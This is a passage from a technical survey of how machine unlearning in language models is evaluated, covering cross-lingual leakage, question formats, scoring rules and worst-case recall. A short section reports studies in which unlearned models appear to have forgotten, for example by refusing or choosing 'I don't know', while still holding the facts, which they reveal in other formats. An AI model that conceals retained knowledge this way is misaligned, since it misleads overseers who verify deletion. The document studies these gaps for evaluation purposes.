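
S(i) = 1 − (1/|L|) × sum of SE(i, l) over all l in L

The Knowledge Separability Score (KSS) then measures whether forget facts have higher forgetting scores than retain facts. KSS-ROC is an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen forget fact has a higher S than a randomly chosen retain fact, with ties counting as half. A second version of KSS uses the normalized probability of the reference answer instead of SE.

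The Knowledge Persistence Score (KPS) starts from the facts that the model fails to give in one base language, l₁. For every other language l₂, the tester computes the share of those facts that the model still gives:

ps(l₁, l₂) = (facts wrong in l₁ but right in l₂) / (facts wrong in l₁)

KPS is the average of ps over all the comparison languages. Lower is better.

In this invented example, the model should forget Melanie Ball and remember Rick Thomas. "Yes" means that it gives the right answer:

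| Fact | English | German | Chinese | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's degree | no | yes | yes | 0.33 |
| Ball's birthplace | no | no | yes | 0.67 |
| Ball's hobby | no | no | no | 1.00 |
| Thomas's degree | yes | yes | yes | 0.00 |
| Thomas's hobby | yes | no | yes | 0.33 |

The result in English is perfect, since the model has lost all three facts about Ball and kept both about Thomas. KSS-ROC over the three languages is 0.92, because the forget fact has the higher score in five of the six pairs and ties in the sixth. With English as the base, ps is 1/3 for German and 2/3 for Chinese, so KPS is 0.50.

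With Chinese as the base, KPS is 0, because the only fact the model fails to give in Chinese is Ball's hobby, which it doesn't give in the other languages either. Yet the model still gives more facts about Ball in Chinese than in any of the other languages. A low KPS therefore means little unless the tester also reports how many facts the model has lost in the base language.

Averaging over languages is also a problem because a fact that remains available in one of ten languages gets a forgetting score of 0.9, although anyone who asks in that language can obtain it. KPS has the same weakness. With seven comparison languages, a score of 0.14 could mean that about one fact in seven remains available in all of them, or that every fact remains available in exactly one. A stricter score would count a fact as forgotten only if the model fails to give it in every language, as Singh and colleagues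 did for rephrased questions.

Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,800 facts about 200 invented people in eight languages, then applied unlearning in the same languages. They held out Afrikaans and Spanish for the tests. The table shows KSS-ROC based on the judge model's verdicts, for forget sets of 1% and 5%. Before unlearning, all the values were close to 0.5, the level of guessing.

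| Method | Training languages, 1% | Held-out languages, 1% | Training languages, 5% | Held-out languages, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Pruning | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.62 |

Pruning switches off selected parts of the model. In the 1% test it seems as good as negative preference optimization, but on KSS-PR, another version of the score, negative preference optimization reached 0.48 and pruning only 0.08. KSS-PR is based on precision, the share of forget facts among all facts above a given forgetting score.

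The two versions can disagree because retain facts far outnumber forget facts. The 1% test has 38 forget facts and 3,762 retain facts. Suppose all 38 forget facts score above a cut-off, but so do 5% of the retain facts, about 188. The false positive rate is only 5%, which looks good on a ROC curve, but 17% of the facts above the cut-off belong to the forget set. Pruning had made the model lose many facts it was supposed to keep.

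Not all of the lower scores in the held-out languages come from surviving knowledge. A retain fact that the model never learned to state in Afrikaans gets a high forgetting score from the start, so KSS cannot be used to distinguish it from a fact that unlearning removed.

Hwang and colleagues report KPS only for negative preference optimization. Averaged over the eight base languages, KPS for the other training languages was 0.15 in the 1% test, 0.37 in the 3% test and 0.31 in the 5% test. For the held-out languages, the average was between 0.10 and 0.15. English had the lowest values, at most 0.17, while Hebrew and Tamil reached 0.44. In this experiment, failure on an English question was better evidence of forgetting than failure on a Hebrew or Tamil one, though it was far from proof.

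### Held-out languages in μ²-Bench

Afrikaans and Spanish both belong to the Indo-European family and use the Latin alphabet. In μ²-Bench, Hwang and colleagues chose more varied held-out languages. The benchmark has 5,000 facts about 250 invented people in 12 languages and two separate settings:

| Setting | Fine-tuning and unlearning | Testing only |
|---|---|---|
| Latin script | English, German, Indonesian, Afrikaans | Spanish, Latvian, Chinese, Urdu |
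| Other scripts | Chinese, Greek, Macedonian, Thai | English, Latvian, Korean, Urdu |

They fine-tuned on data about 200 of the people and held out the other 50 to test whether an outsider could tell who had been in the training data. They tested gradient ascent, gradient difference, negative preference optimization and LingTea, a method that Choi and colleagues designed in 2024 for multilingual unlearning.

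Facts spread to languages that were absent from the fine-tuning. Before unlearning, Gemma3-12B in the Latin-script setting gave the right answer to 77% of the forget questions in the four held-out languages. Some of these answers are probably lucky guesses. The figures below, all percentages, are for the 1% forget set:

| Model and setting | Method | Probability, training languages | Judge, training languages | Probability, held-out | Judge, held-out |
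|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B, Latin script | none | 100.0 | 100.0 | 55.8 | 76.9 |
| | Negative preference optimization | 47.9 | 83.1 | 26.1 | 67.5 |
| | LingTea | 45.3 | 91.9 | 25.9 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, other scripts | none | 99.7 | 99.4 | 46.9 | 26.9 |
| | Negative preference optimization | 39.0 | 8.8 | 28.7 | 5.0 |
| | LingTea | 42.9 | 14.4 | 28.6 | 3.8 |

Unlearning roughly halved the probability that Gemma3 assigned to the reference answers in the held-out languages, but the judge model still marked nearly as many of its answers correct as before. The probability score also showed more forgetting with LingTea than with negative preference optimization, while the judge's results showed the opposite.

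After LingTea, Gemma3 and Qwen2.5 both give the reference answers in their training languages an average probability of a little over 40%, but Gemma3 still answers 92% of the questions correctly and Qwen2.5 only 14%. A tester who reported only the probabilities would have concluded that the two models had forgotten about equally.

Hwang and colleagues compared the four methods on seven measures of forgetting, in 12 combinations of model, setting and size of forget set. LingTea came first in 58 of 84 comparisons in the training languages and 72 of 84 in the held-out languages. They conclude that multilingual unlearning needs methods designed for it.

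A method can rank first and still leave facts in the model. On Gemma3 with the 5% forget set in the Latin-script setting, LingTea had the best judge scores of the four methods, but the judge still found the right fact in 94% of the answers in the training languages and 71% in the held-out ones.

Neither script nor the amount of training data available in a language predicted where forgetting would spread. Some patterns held for one model in one setting, but none held for both models in both settings.

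### Why studies of transfer disagree

Several studies have applied unlearning in one language and measured the effect in others. Their results range from almost no transfer to almost complete transfer:

| Study | Languages in which the model learned the facts | Score | Effect in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skow and colleagues, SimNPO | one | residual access R | about 18% of access left |
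| Skow and colleagues, SimNPO in English | six | residual access R | 64% to 77% left in eight of nine models |
| *Multilingual Amnesia* | ten | probability as a share of its earlier value | mostly limited to the unlearning language |
| Xiang and colleagues | one | entailment between output and reference answer | highly variable |
| Shao and colleagues | ten | exact match, ROUGE-L, embedding similarity | almost complete |

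The first two rows are the most useful to compare because they share an unlearning method, a score and a stopping rule. When the model had learned the facts in one language, unlearning in that language also removed most of the access through other languages, but when it had learned them in six, unlearning in English left most of the access through the other five. A fact that the model can recall in German only because it learned it in English seems easier to remove than one it also learned directly in German. The two experiments used different sets of languages, so the comparison is suggestive rather than controlled.

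*Multilingual Amnesia* trained Aya-Expanse-8B on TOFU in ten languages, then made it unlearn two of TOFU's fictitious authors in one language at a time. The three unlearning methods produced similar patterns of transfer between languages, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.92.

Transfer was also uneven. Unlearning in English reduced the probability of the Russian answers to 0.38 of its earlier value, and unlearning in Russian reduced that of the English answers to 0.20. Unlearning in Farsi reduced the Arabic figure to 0.31, but unlearning in Arabic had little effect on the Farsi figure. Transfer tended to be stronger between languages with similar syntax, but the correlation was only 0.35 to 0.40, so syntactic similarity accounts for 12% to 16% of the variation.

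These ratios are hard to interpret because they leave out the retain-only model. If the Russian answers had a probability of 0.95 before unlearning and 0.30 under a retain-only model, even perfect unlearning would give a ratio of 0.32. The observed ratio of 0.38 would then correspond to an R of 0.09, which is nearly complete removal. If the retain-only probability were instead close to zero, the same ratio would mean that more than a third of the access remained.

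*Multilingual Amnesia* reports a very different result for stereotypes. After the researchers trained the same model to choose "Unknown" in place of a stereotyped answer to English multiple-choice questions, it chose far fewer stereotyped answers in all ten languages. This experiment gave the model a replacement answer and scored its choice among options, so it doesn't show that stereotypes are easier to remove than facts. The model may have learned to choose "Unknown" in general.

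Xiang and colleagues used a model that decides whether the output and the reference answer each follow logically from the other. This score allows for rewording, so it avoids the main fault of ROUGE-L, but it cannot show a large drop in points where the score was already low before unlearning. Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned in English, scored 93 out of 100 on English questions but only between 10 and 15 in Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. Unlearning in English lowered the English score by 90 points and the others by 4 to 9. Transfer to the other languages looks very small in points, but as a share of the starting score it ranges from 29% in Chinese to 64% in German.

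Their tests of unlearning in a different language from the one in which the model learned the facts are more informative. When Qwen2.5 had learned the facts in Turkish, unlearning in English lowered the Turkish score by 55 points out of 99, and unlearning in Chinese lowered it by 17. When it had learned them in Chinese, unlearning in English did not change the Chinese score on average. The starting scores in these tests were 82 or higher, so they can't explain the difference.

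Two other studies, *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* and *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, used TOFU's forget quality. Shao and colleagues cite the first among the studies that found that the characteristics of the languages influence transfer. Forget quality does not show in which direction the unlearned model differs from the retain-only one. A model that has kept a fact in Hindi and one that has suppressed it far below the retain-only level can both fail, although their R values would have opposite signs.

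### Forgetting everywhere or in one language only

All of these studies count unlearning as a failure if the model can still access the fact in another language. Shao and colleagues point out that this depends on the goal, which can be common (the model should lose the fact in every language) or language-conditioned (it should lose the fact in one language and keep it in the others).

The common goal matches the usual meaning of unlearning and has a clear standard, the retain-only model. The language-conditioned goal lacks such a standard because a model trained on the fact in nine languages might still know it in the tenth, while a model trained without it in any language would lack knowledge it should have. Shao and colleagues present this goal as a stress test of control over unlearning, not as deletion of data.

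The study pairs each topic the model should forget with a similar one it should remember, such as Hurricane Helene with Hurricane Milton, to test whether it forgets only the intended topic. All the topics date from after the release of Llama 3.1, the model tested.

The same score can mean success under one goal and failure under the other. If a model has unlearned a fact in English and its ROUGE-L is close to zero for German questions about it, this looks like success under the common goal, but under the language-conditioned goal it looks as if forgetting has spread too far.

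If the model gave the right answer in Chinese, both verdicts would be wrong, the first because the model had leaked the answer and the second because it had not lost the knowledge. Language confusion also makes the second goal ambiguous, since "forgetting in English" could apply to English questions or to English answers. Shao and colleagues define it by the language of the question, so a correct Chinese reply to an English question would count as a failure to forget.

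Shao and colleagues conclude that forgetting remained incomplete under the common goal, because the scores in other languages were higher than in the unlearning language. The comparison with their retain-only model suggests otherwise. The first two columns average over all ten unlearning languages, and the judge model's scores are for unlearning in English only. All three measure access to the forget facts in languages other than the unlearning one:

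| Model | ROUGE-L | Exact match | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Retain-only | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| SimNPO | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Gradient difference | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Before rounding, every method scores below the retain-only model on every measure. On average, then, the methods removed too much access in other languages, but there were still leaks between some languages. After unlearning in Bengali with gradient difference, ROUGE-L for English questions was 0.52, far above the retain-only level. After unlearning in English with the same method, ROUGE-L for Bengali questions was 0.01.

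Under the language-conditioned goal, forgetting spread too far. In the other languages, the highest ROUGE-L for any method was 0.18 after unlearning, compared with 0.81 before.

If a model answers in a different language from the reference answers, its ROUGE-L score could also fall below that of the retain-only model, whose wrong answers still share some words with the reference answers. Shao and colleagues do not report which languages the models answered in.

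The judge model's scores make it unlikely that many correct answers were hidden in this way, at least after unlearning in English. If the judge accepted correct answers in any language, many such answers would have raised its scores well above 0.09. The same holds for the language-conditioned goal, where the judge found the forget facts in at most 17% of the answers to questions in other languages.

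The effect on the retain facts is less certain because the two scores differ. Under the language-conditioned goal, negative preference optimization lowered ROUGE-L for retain questions in other languages from 0.80 to 0.33, which would mean it destroyed most of the neighbouring knowledge. The judge model's score, again for unlearning in English only, fell only from 0.79 to 0.74, suggesting little harm.

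Unlearning in English may do less damage than unlearning in the other nine languages. But correct answers in the wrong language, or in different words, would produce the same gap. ROUGE-L for the English runs alone would help distinguish these explanations.

Shao and colleagues also instructed the models to answer in a different language from the question. Under the common goal, this lowered average ROUGE-L on the forget set from 0.066 to 0.024, so the instruction did not bring out more facts. Scores on the retain set also fell, which suggests that switching languages made it harder for the models to state any fact. The experiment measures how well the models follow instructions as well as what they know, and it can't show how often they switch languages without being told to.

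## Question wording and answer format

A model that has unlearned Melanie Ball's profile may fail to state her education level when a tester asks for it, yet pick the right letter when the tester gives it a list of degrees. Both questions are in English and ask for the same fact, and they differ only in the form of the question and the answer.

### What the scorer reads

| Format | Example | What the scorer reads | Expected score from guessing |
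|---|---|---|---|
| Free answer | What is the education level of Melanie Ball? | a sentence | 33% if there are three levels |
| Fill-in-the-blank | Melanie Ball holds a ___ degree. | a word or phrase | 33% if there are three levels |
| True/false | Melanie Ball holds a master's degree. | "True" or "False" | 50% |
| Multiple choice | A: bachelor's, B: master's, C: doctorate, D: none | a letter | 25% |

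Each scorer is designed for a certain kind of answer. If the model replies to the multiple-choice question with "She holds a master's degree," it reveals the fact, but a scorer that accepts only "B" counts the fact as forgotten.

When a model gives structured output, such as a JSON record with a field for the degree, a program has to parse the record before it can compare the field with the reference answer. If a bracket is missing, the test can miss a leak in that field and record no answer. The two benchmarks described next compare several formats, but neither includes structured output.

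### Unlearning in one format and testing in another

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, tested the unlearning of information about 200 famous people with a benchmark called ORT. It has free-answer, fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice questions, plus a task in which the model spells out the answer one character at a time. The score is the probability the model assigns to the right answer, or to the right letter in multiple choice.

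The table shows by what percentage this probability fell in Llama 3 8B. The first number in each cell is for the forget set and the second for the retain set:

| Method | Free answer | Spelled out | Fill-in-the-blank | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal tuning | 58 / 48 | 19 / 14 | 34 / 29 | 6 / 5 |
| Direct preference optimization | 49 / 33 | 12 / 6 | 27 / 20 | 4 / 1 |
| Gradient ascent | 42 / 8 | 15 / 4 | 49 / 21 | 20 / 8 |
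| Negative preference optimization | 47 / 6 | 17 / 5 | 53 / 21 | 20 / 7 |

Refusal tuning trains the model to answer "I don't know". Multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions cover the same facts, so the fair comparison of its effect is between those two formats, 34% with 6%. Refusal tuning seems to work ten times better on free answers than on multiple choice, but the free answers cover different facts, which they share with the spelling task.

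Ye and colleagues give two explanations. Refusal tuning and direct preference optimization train on question-answer pairs, so the model learns to refuse prompts that look like those questions. Results on the retain set support this, since refusal tuning lowered scores on free-form answers there almost as much as on the forget set. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization train on running text about the person. They make a token such as "1947" less probable after Stephen King's name, but they don't directly suppress the letter A, which may stand for 1947 in a multiple-choice question, or the separate digits 1, 9, 4 and 7.

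Part of the gap comes from chance. If the questions have four options, the right letter would still get a probability of about 25% after complete forgetting. Llama 3 started at 71.5%, so complete forgetting would lower this by 65% rather than 100%. Gradient ascent achieved 31% of that possible reduction and refusal tuning 9%. Both figures are still well below the 49% and 34% measured with fill-in-the-blank questions about the same facts.

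The pattern also depends on the model. On Mistral 7B, refusal tuning lowered the multiple-choice probability by 11% and gradient ascent lowered it by 3%, whereas on Llama 3 gradient ascent had the larger effect. Negative preference optimization cut the probability of spelled-out answers by 80%, but it also cut it by 72% on the retain set, so the drop was mostly a general loss of the ability to spell out answers.

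Ye and colleagues propose a method that targets the person instead of the answers. It changes one layer so that the model's internal representation of Stephen King becomes that of someone else, such as Donald Trump, and the model answers with facts about Trump. On Llama 3, this lowered the forget-set probability more than the other four methods did in every format. The drop was 60% for fill-in-the-blank questions but only 24% for multiple-choice questions about the same facts.

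Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage to general abilities. Refusal tuning and direct preference optimization hardly changed the models' scores on two such tests, MMLU and TruthfulQA, but clearly lowered their scores on TriviaQA, which requires free-form answers.

### A true/false score worse than guessing

In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested whether models can unlearn claims from published papers. For each claim, they had GPT-5 write two questions in each of four formats: multiple choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank, and assertion-reason, in which the model judges whether two statements are true and whether one explains the other. They kept the questions that OLMo-3-7B, an openly available model, could answer, and divided them into two forget sets about the same claims. They used one set for unlearning and the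 other to test whether the claim itself was gone.

After gradient difference on the first set, errors there rose from 6% to 42%. On the second set they rose only from 11% to 12%. The results by format are harder to interpret, because the formats differ in how often a guess succeeds. The fill-in-the-blank questions print two choices next to the blank, so they are really two-option questions. A standard correction for guessing is:

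corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

It gives 1 for perfect accuracy and 0 for the level of guessing. The correction is not part of the study:

| Format | Chance | Accuracy, set used for unlearning | Corrected | Accuracy, other set | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 25% | 85% | 0.80 | 93% | 0.91 |
| Fill-in-the-blank | 50% | 61% | 0.23 | 83% | 0.65 |
| True/false | 50% | 33% | −0.35 | 100% | 1.00 |

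Paul and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions resist unlearning, while true/false questions show stronger forgetting. After the correction, fill-in-the-blank no longer looks resistant. The true/false result can't be plain forgetting, because accuracy was about a third and a model that had lost the claims would be right about half the time.

The published examples suggest another explanation. Each claim has a true statement followed by a false one, and the first set seems to contain the true statements and the second the false ones. Unlearning on the first set would then teach the model to avoid the word "True". It would answer "False" to most statements in the first set and all of those in the second, which would produce exactly these scores.

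The reverse experiment is consistent with this. After unlearning on the second set, the model got 50% of that set's true/false questions wrong, but only 1% of the first set's. A test would avoid this problem if it put a true and a false version of each claim in the same set and gave credit only when the model judged both correctly.

### Models that no longer follow the format

The scoring rule determines whether a badly formatted answer counts as forgotten. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, compared three rules on multiple-choice questions about images. One takes the letter the model rates highest, as WMDP does. A strict rule accepts a written answer only if it begins with the right letter or matches the right option's text. A lenient rule accepts the right letter anywhere in the answer.

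The rules usually ranked the models in nearly the same order. But after strong unlearning with negative preference optimization, one model began listing several letters in its answers. The lenient rule gave this model 90% on the forget set, but Khan and colleagues got 67% when they compared the letter scores. The lenient rule therefore produced false alarms. A strict rule can miss leaks if the model states the right answer in an unexpected form.

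The lenient rule failed completely when the prompt did not list the options. A model that had not been trained on the questions scored 87%, presumably because a letter such as A turns up in almost any English sentence. When Khan and colleagues scored the same outputs against a wrong letter, the model still got 84%. This check is easy to copy, and it matters because a scorer that gives wrong answers nearly the same score as right ones can't detect forgetting.

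Comparing the scores a model gives to each answer letter has the opposite weakness, because it always produces an answer, even when the model can no longer write one. Singh and colleagues found that unlearning with gradient difference lowered a model's MMLU score only from 59.6% to 57.5%. But when a judge model compared the unlearned model's written answers with the original model's, the unlearned model won 22% of the time, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean equal quality. Many of its answers repeated a single token.

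The same weakness affects WMDP, in which a score close to 25% counts as successful forgetting. A model that has lost the knowledge would get this score, but so would one that always chooses the same letter, if the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters.

Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, added "I don't know" to WMDP's biology questions as option E. Models unlearned with gradient-ascent methods chose E far more often than other models did. They chose it about as often when E read "I like the weather in California", so choosing "I don't know" doesn't show that they were admitting ignorance. When the researchers moved the extra option to a random position, models unlearned with negative preference optimization chose "I don't know" 19% of the time and the sentence about the weather 18%, close to the 20% expected from picking one of the five options at random.

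Free answers can mislead in the other direction. Gu and colleagues tested a method that trains models to say "I don't know" to questions about the forget set. The model often refused in free answers but still answered the multiple-choice questions with high accuracy, so a tester who read only the free answers would have missed the remaining knowledge.

Some refusals also disappear when the user asks again. A model that had gone through RMU and then refusal training refused 63% of the questions at first, but only 26% of the questions both at first and after a follow-up. An answer on the second try doesn't prove that the model knew the fact, because it may have invented the answer.

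### Changing the order of the options

A multiple-choice score can also depend on the position of the correct answer. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,000 questions, including a forget set of 100 that it was meant to unlearn, and trained a retain-only model on the other 900. On questions from the MMBench benchmark, the fine-tuned model got 99% of the forget set right. Before any unlearning, shifting the options by one or two places lowered its score to 88%, while the retain-only model stayed at 81%. Much of what the fine-tuned model had learned depended on the order of the options.

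A reordering test on such a model reveals little about the underlying facts. The researchers therefore trained new models on four orders of every question and kept the reversed order for testing. They then applied six unlearning methods at three strengths, using only the original order.

On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the unlearned models failed some forget questions in the original order but answered 25% of those correctly in every reordered version. The figure for the retain-only model was 6%. Khan and colleagues conclude that unlearning can suppress the answer to the original version of a question without removing the knowledge. On MMBench the figures were 9% and 7%, too close to suggest hidden knowledge.

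The 6% figure is based on very little data. The retain-only model answered 82 of the 100 ScienceQA forget questions correctly in the original order, so the figure must represent one of the 18 questions it got wrong. The experiment also used only one base model and one random seed.

The two percentages also cover different questions. The retain-only model failed only the questions it could not work out from its other knowledge. The unlearned models also failed questions that the retain-only model could answer without having been trained on them. If an unlearned model answers such a question correctly after reordering, its failure depended on the order, but it did not necessarily remember the training data. A fairer comparison would use only the 18 questions the retain-only model failed.

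Paul and colleagues tested a model on ten four-option questions, with the options in all 24 possible orders. The model answered 227 of the 240 versions correctly before unlearning and 114 afterwards, so its failures were not limited to one answer position. It could have answered about five questions correctly in every order, or all ten in about half of the orders, so the total does not show how many claims survived unlearning.

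### Counting a fact as remembered if any prompt reveals it

Singh and colleagues avoid this ambiguity with their rule that a fact counts as forgotten only if the model fails on every version of the question. With I(i, j) equal to 1 if the model answers prompt j about fact i correctly and 0 otherwise, the score for N facts and k prompts is:

worst-case recall = (1/N) × sum over all facts i of the largest I(i, j) among the k prompts

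For each of the 100 forget questions in Less Prominent Facts, three language models wrote five rephrasings each. The researchers used every rephrasing twice, once alone and once after three randomly chosen retain questions with their answers, which encourage the tested model to answer instead of refusing. A judge model checked the answers to the resulting 30 prompts per fact.

Before unlearning, Llama-3.2-3B correctly answered about 45% of the questions in their original wording and 76% in at least one version. After unlearning, counting a correct answer to any version raised accuracy by up to 43 percentage points, the largest increase being for RMU. On RWKU's ordinary questions, where the comparison with ROUGE already showed this effect, the increase after unlearning was 6 to 28 points.

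The two kinds of prompt can elicit different facts. After unlearning with gradient difference on RWKU, the rephrasings elicited 11.5% of the facts and the prompts with retain questions elicited 12.4%. Together they elicited 22.1%, so very few facts were elicited by both. This total is close to the 22.5% expected if the two kinds of success were independent, which suggests that the model gave correct answers only sporadically.

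The model trained with negative preference optimization, by contrast, recalled 42.0% of the facts with one kind of prompt, 49.6% with the other, and 50.4% with the two combined, so both kinds drew out largely the same facts. The model could still give these facts when the question was worded in many different ways. The worst-case score does not distinguish this stable recall from recall that depends on the wording.

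Singh and colleagues also tried fill-in-the-blank questions and hints giving the first few letters of the answer. Adding these raised the worst-case score by one point for negative preference optimization and not at all for the other methods. This is consistent with ORT, where gradient ascent and negative preference optimization also transferred well to fill-in-the-blank questions. The reported extra formats do not include multiple choice, where ORT found a much weaker effect.

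The paper's own unlearning method, JensUn, trains the model to answer "No idea" to questions about what it should forget, while keeping its other outputs close to those of the original model. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions. This measure has an upper limit, which makes training more stable. On Less Prominent Facts, JensUn reached a worst-case recall of 0%, compared with 12% for RMU and 32% for direct preference optimization.

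### Why the retain-only model must take the same test

Worst-case recall can only rise as the tester adds prompts. Some of the increase may come from guessing. If a model that knows nothing has a chance g of guessing the answer, and its guesses are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − g)^k

With four options and five attempts, this is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. The same formula gives:

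| Possible answers | 1 prompt | 5 prompts | 15 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, such as gender | 50% | 97% | more than 99.9% |
| 3, such as education level | 33% | 87% | 99.8% |
| 4, as in multiple choice | 25% | 76% | 98.7% |
| 100 | 1% | 5% | 14% |

Singh and colleagues criticize TOFU for including yes/no questions, which a model can easily guess correctly at least once in several attempts. They limit their own questions to specific names, dates and places. This keeps lucky guesses rare, but it also excludes facts such as gender, which a person may well want deleted.

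The formula's value can't simply be subtracted from the result, because real guesses are rarely independent or evenly spread. A model that has never read about Melanie Ball will probably infer from her first name that she is a woman, however the question is worded. A TOFU question such as whether an author has received international recognition suggests the answer "yes". In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the retain-only models answered 77% to 85% of the forget questions correctly at the first attempt, far more than random guessing would give.

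A better correction uses a retain-only model that answers the same prompts under the same rule. Its worst-case recall, O, takes the place of chance in the correction for guessing, and the unlearned model's worst-case recall, U, takes the place of accuracy:

excess recall = (U − O) / (1 − O)

Suppose a test uses five prompts with four options each, and O is 0.76. An unlearned model with a worst-case recall of 0.82 looks as if it has kept most of the facts, but its excess recall is only 0.25. If both models score 0.76, the test gives no evidence that anything remains.

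For gender, O would be about 0.97 even if the retain-only model guessed at random. That would leave only three facts in a hundred to distinguish a model that knows from one that doesn't, so the worst-case rule is of little use here. Counting how often each model is right works better. If guesses are independent, an uninformed model gets all five prompts about a person's gender right only 3% of the time, while a model that remembers would usually do so. However, this stricter count can miss a fact that the model reveals in only one wording.

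Without this comparison, the worst-case rule also favours models that refuse to answer. A model that always outputs "No idea" has a recall of 0% however many prompts the tester adds, while the recall of a retain-only model that guesses freely rises towards 100% on questions with few possible answers. The retain-only model would then appear to have forgotten least, even though it meets the ideal of unlearning.

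Nobody has a retain-only model for the real-world facts in RWKU and Less Prominent Facts. A tester could estimate the effect of guessing by asking the same kinds of questions about invented people the model has never read about. The estimate would be only approximate, because a model may know related facts about real people and events that help it guess.

### Why retained facts need an average

One successful prompt is enough to reveal a fact in the forget set, and a person who wants it can keep trying. Singh and colleagues justify the worst-case rule by citing privacy law and requests to delete personal data, where the aim is to stop anyone from recovering the information.

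The retain-set score should measure how reliably the model still answers an ordinary user, who normally asks once. Singh and colleagues therefore average the results over seven wordings of each retain question. Counting a fact as kept if any wording succeeded would hide damage. If successes were independent, a model that answered each wording correctly 30% of the time would appear to have kept 92% of its knowledge. Requiring success on every wording would be too strict, since a model that was right 90% of the time would score only 48% under the same assumption.

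An average can still hide damage concentrated in certain topics or questions. After unlearning with JensUn, 4.2% of 4,000 answers to retain questions were refusals or repeated fragments of the refusal phrase. The share was 0.5% for questions about space missions but 9.0% for those related to the Cod Wars, the fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. About 12% of the retain questions drew a refusal in at least one of ten wordings.

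The forget and retain scores are also hard to compare with each other, because each is meaningful only against scores computed under the same rule. Before unlearning, Llama-3.2-3B scored 76% on the forget set and 60% on the retain set, but its forget score was only about 45% with one wording per question. Its higher forget score therefore doesn't show that it knew the forget topics better.

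## Comparing meaning by translation, embeddings and entailment

If a model answers in Chinese and reveals Melanie Ball's degree, a tester can still check the output against reference answers by translating the output, adding reference answers in other languages, or using a small model that compares meaning across languages. None of these methods requires a judge model, but some errors remain.

### Translating the output before scoring

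In translate-then-score, a program translates the output into English, and the tester compares the translation with the English reference answer. For example, the Chinese answer "Melanie Ball 拥有硕士学位" means that she holds a master's degree, but its ROUGE-L recall before translation is 0.33 because only her name matches the reference. If the program translates it as "Melanie Ball holds a master's degree", recall rises to 1.

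Translation removes the error caused by the language of the answer, but not the error caused by its wording. If the program writes "Melanie Ball obtained a master's", recall is 0.67, lower than the 0.83 for the false English answer that she holds a doctoral degree.

Answers that mix languages are harder to translate. For example, a language detector will probably label "Melanie Ball holds a 硕士 (master's) degree" as English, so the tester may not translate it.

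In *Knowledge Beyond Language*, Hwang and colleagues translated both the outputs and the reference answers into English with NLLB-200, Meta's translation model, before a judge model compared them. If an output and its reference answer are in the same language, the translator may make the same mistake in both, and they will still match. If the model being tested answered in a different language from the reference, a mistake is more likely to affect only one of them.

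School assessments also translate pupils' answers into English before scoring them, so that one scoring system can serve many countries. *Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Linguistic-Integrated Reliability Audit* (2026) compares this approach with using the original answers, and cites evidence that translation measurably changes the meaning that embeddings capture.

Translation models can also repair damaged text. Peters and Martins (2024) found in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* that recent models cope far better with spelling errors and other noise than earlier ones. In an example from *LLMs Are Zero-Shot Context-Aware Simultaneous Translators* (2024), speech-recognition software had turned "Hezbollah" into "his bala". Llama-3 restored the name in its German translation, while NLLB-200 translated the error literally as "seine Bala".

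Unlearned models sometimes produce garbled answers, and a translator can distort an unlearning test either by guessing what they mean or by translating them literally. Suppose a model writes only 士, the second character of 硕士 (master's degree). The Chinese words for a bachelor's degree and a doctorate also end in 士, so the output doesn't show which degree the person holds. If the translator guesses "master's", it creates a false alarm. A literal translation can turn a misspelling that any reader would understand into nonsense, which causes the test to miss a leak.

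### Reference answers in every language

The tester can translate the reference answer once into every test language instead of translating each output, then score each output against all the versions and keep the highest score. Multilingual benchmarks already contain these versions. In the 2025 experiments by Hwang and colleagues, Qwen2's Chinese reply to a German question scored 0 against the German reference answer. The data set also had a Chinese reference answer stating the same fact, so keeping the highest score would probably have detected the leak.

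The tester also needs a score that works without spaces between words. chrF++ counts shared runs of one to six characters and shared runs of one or two words. For each of these eight kinds of run, it computes precision and recall as ROUGE-L does for words. With P and R as the averages, the usual formula is:

chrF++ = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

This gives recall more weight than precision. Counting characters avoids the false zero scores that word-splitting programs cause in Chinese and Japanese, and it gives partial credit when an output has "degrees" where the reference has "degree".

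The answers below are invented, but their scores follow from the formula. The last column takes the better match from an English reference answer and a Chinese one:

| Output | Reveals the degree? | English reference | Best of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Ball holds a doctoral degree | no | 66 | 66 |
| She completed graduate study at master's level | yes | 23 | 23 |
| Melanie Ball 拥有硕士学位 (master's) | yes | 32 | 100 |
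| Melanie Ball 拥有学士学位 (bachelor's) | no | 32 | 73 |
| Melanie Ball holds a 硕士 degree | yes | 67 | 67 |

Using the Chinese reference answer fixes the score of the correct Chinese answer. But it also raises the score of the false Chinese answer, which differs from the correct one by one character, to 73, above the mixed answer that reveals the degree. Giving the wrong degree in English lowers the score by about as many points as giving the right degree in Chinese.

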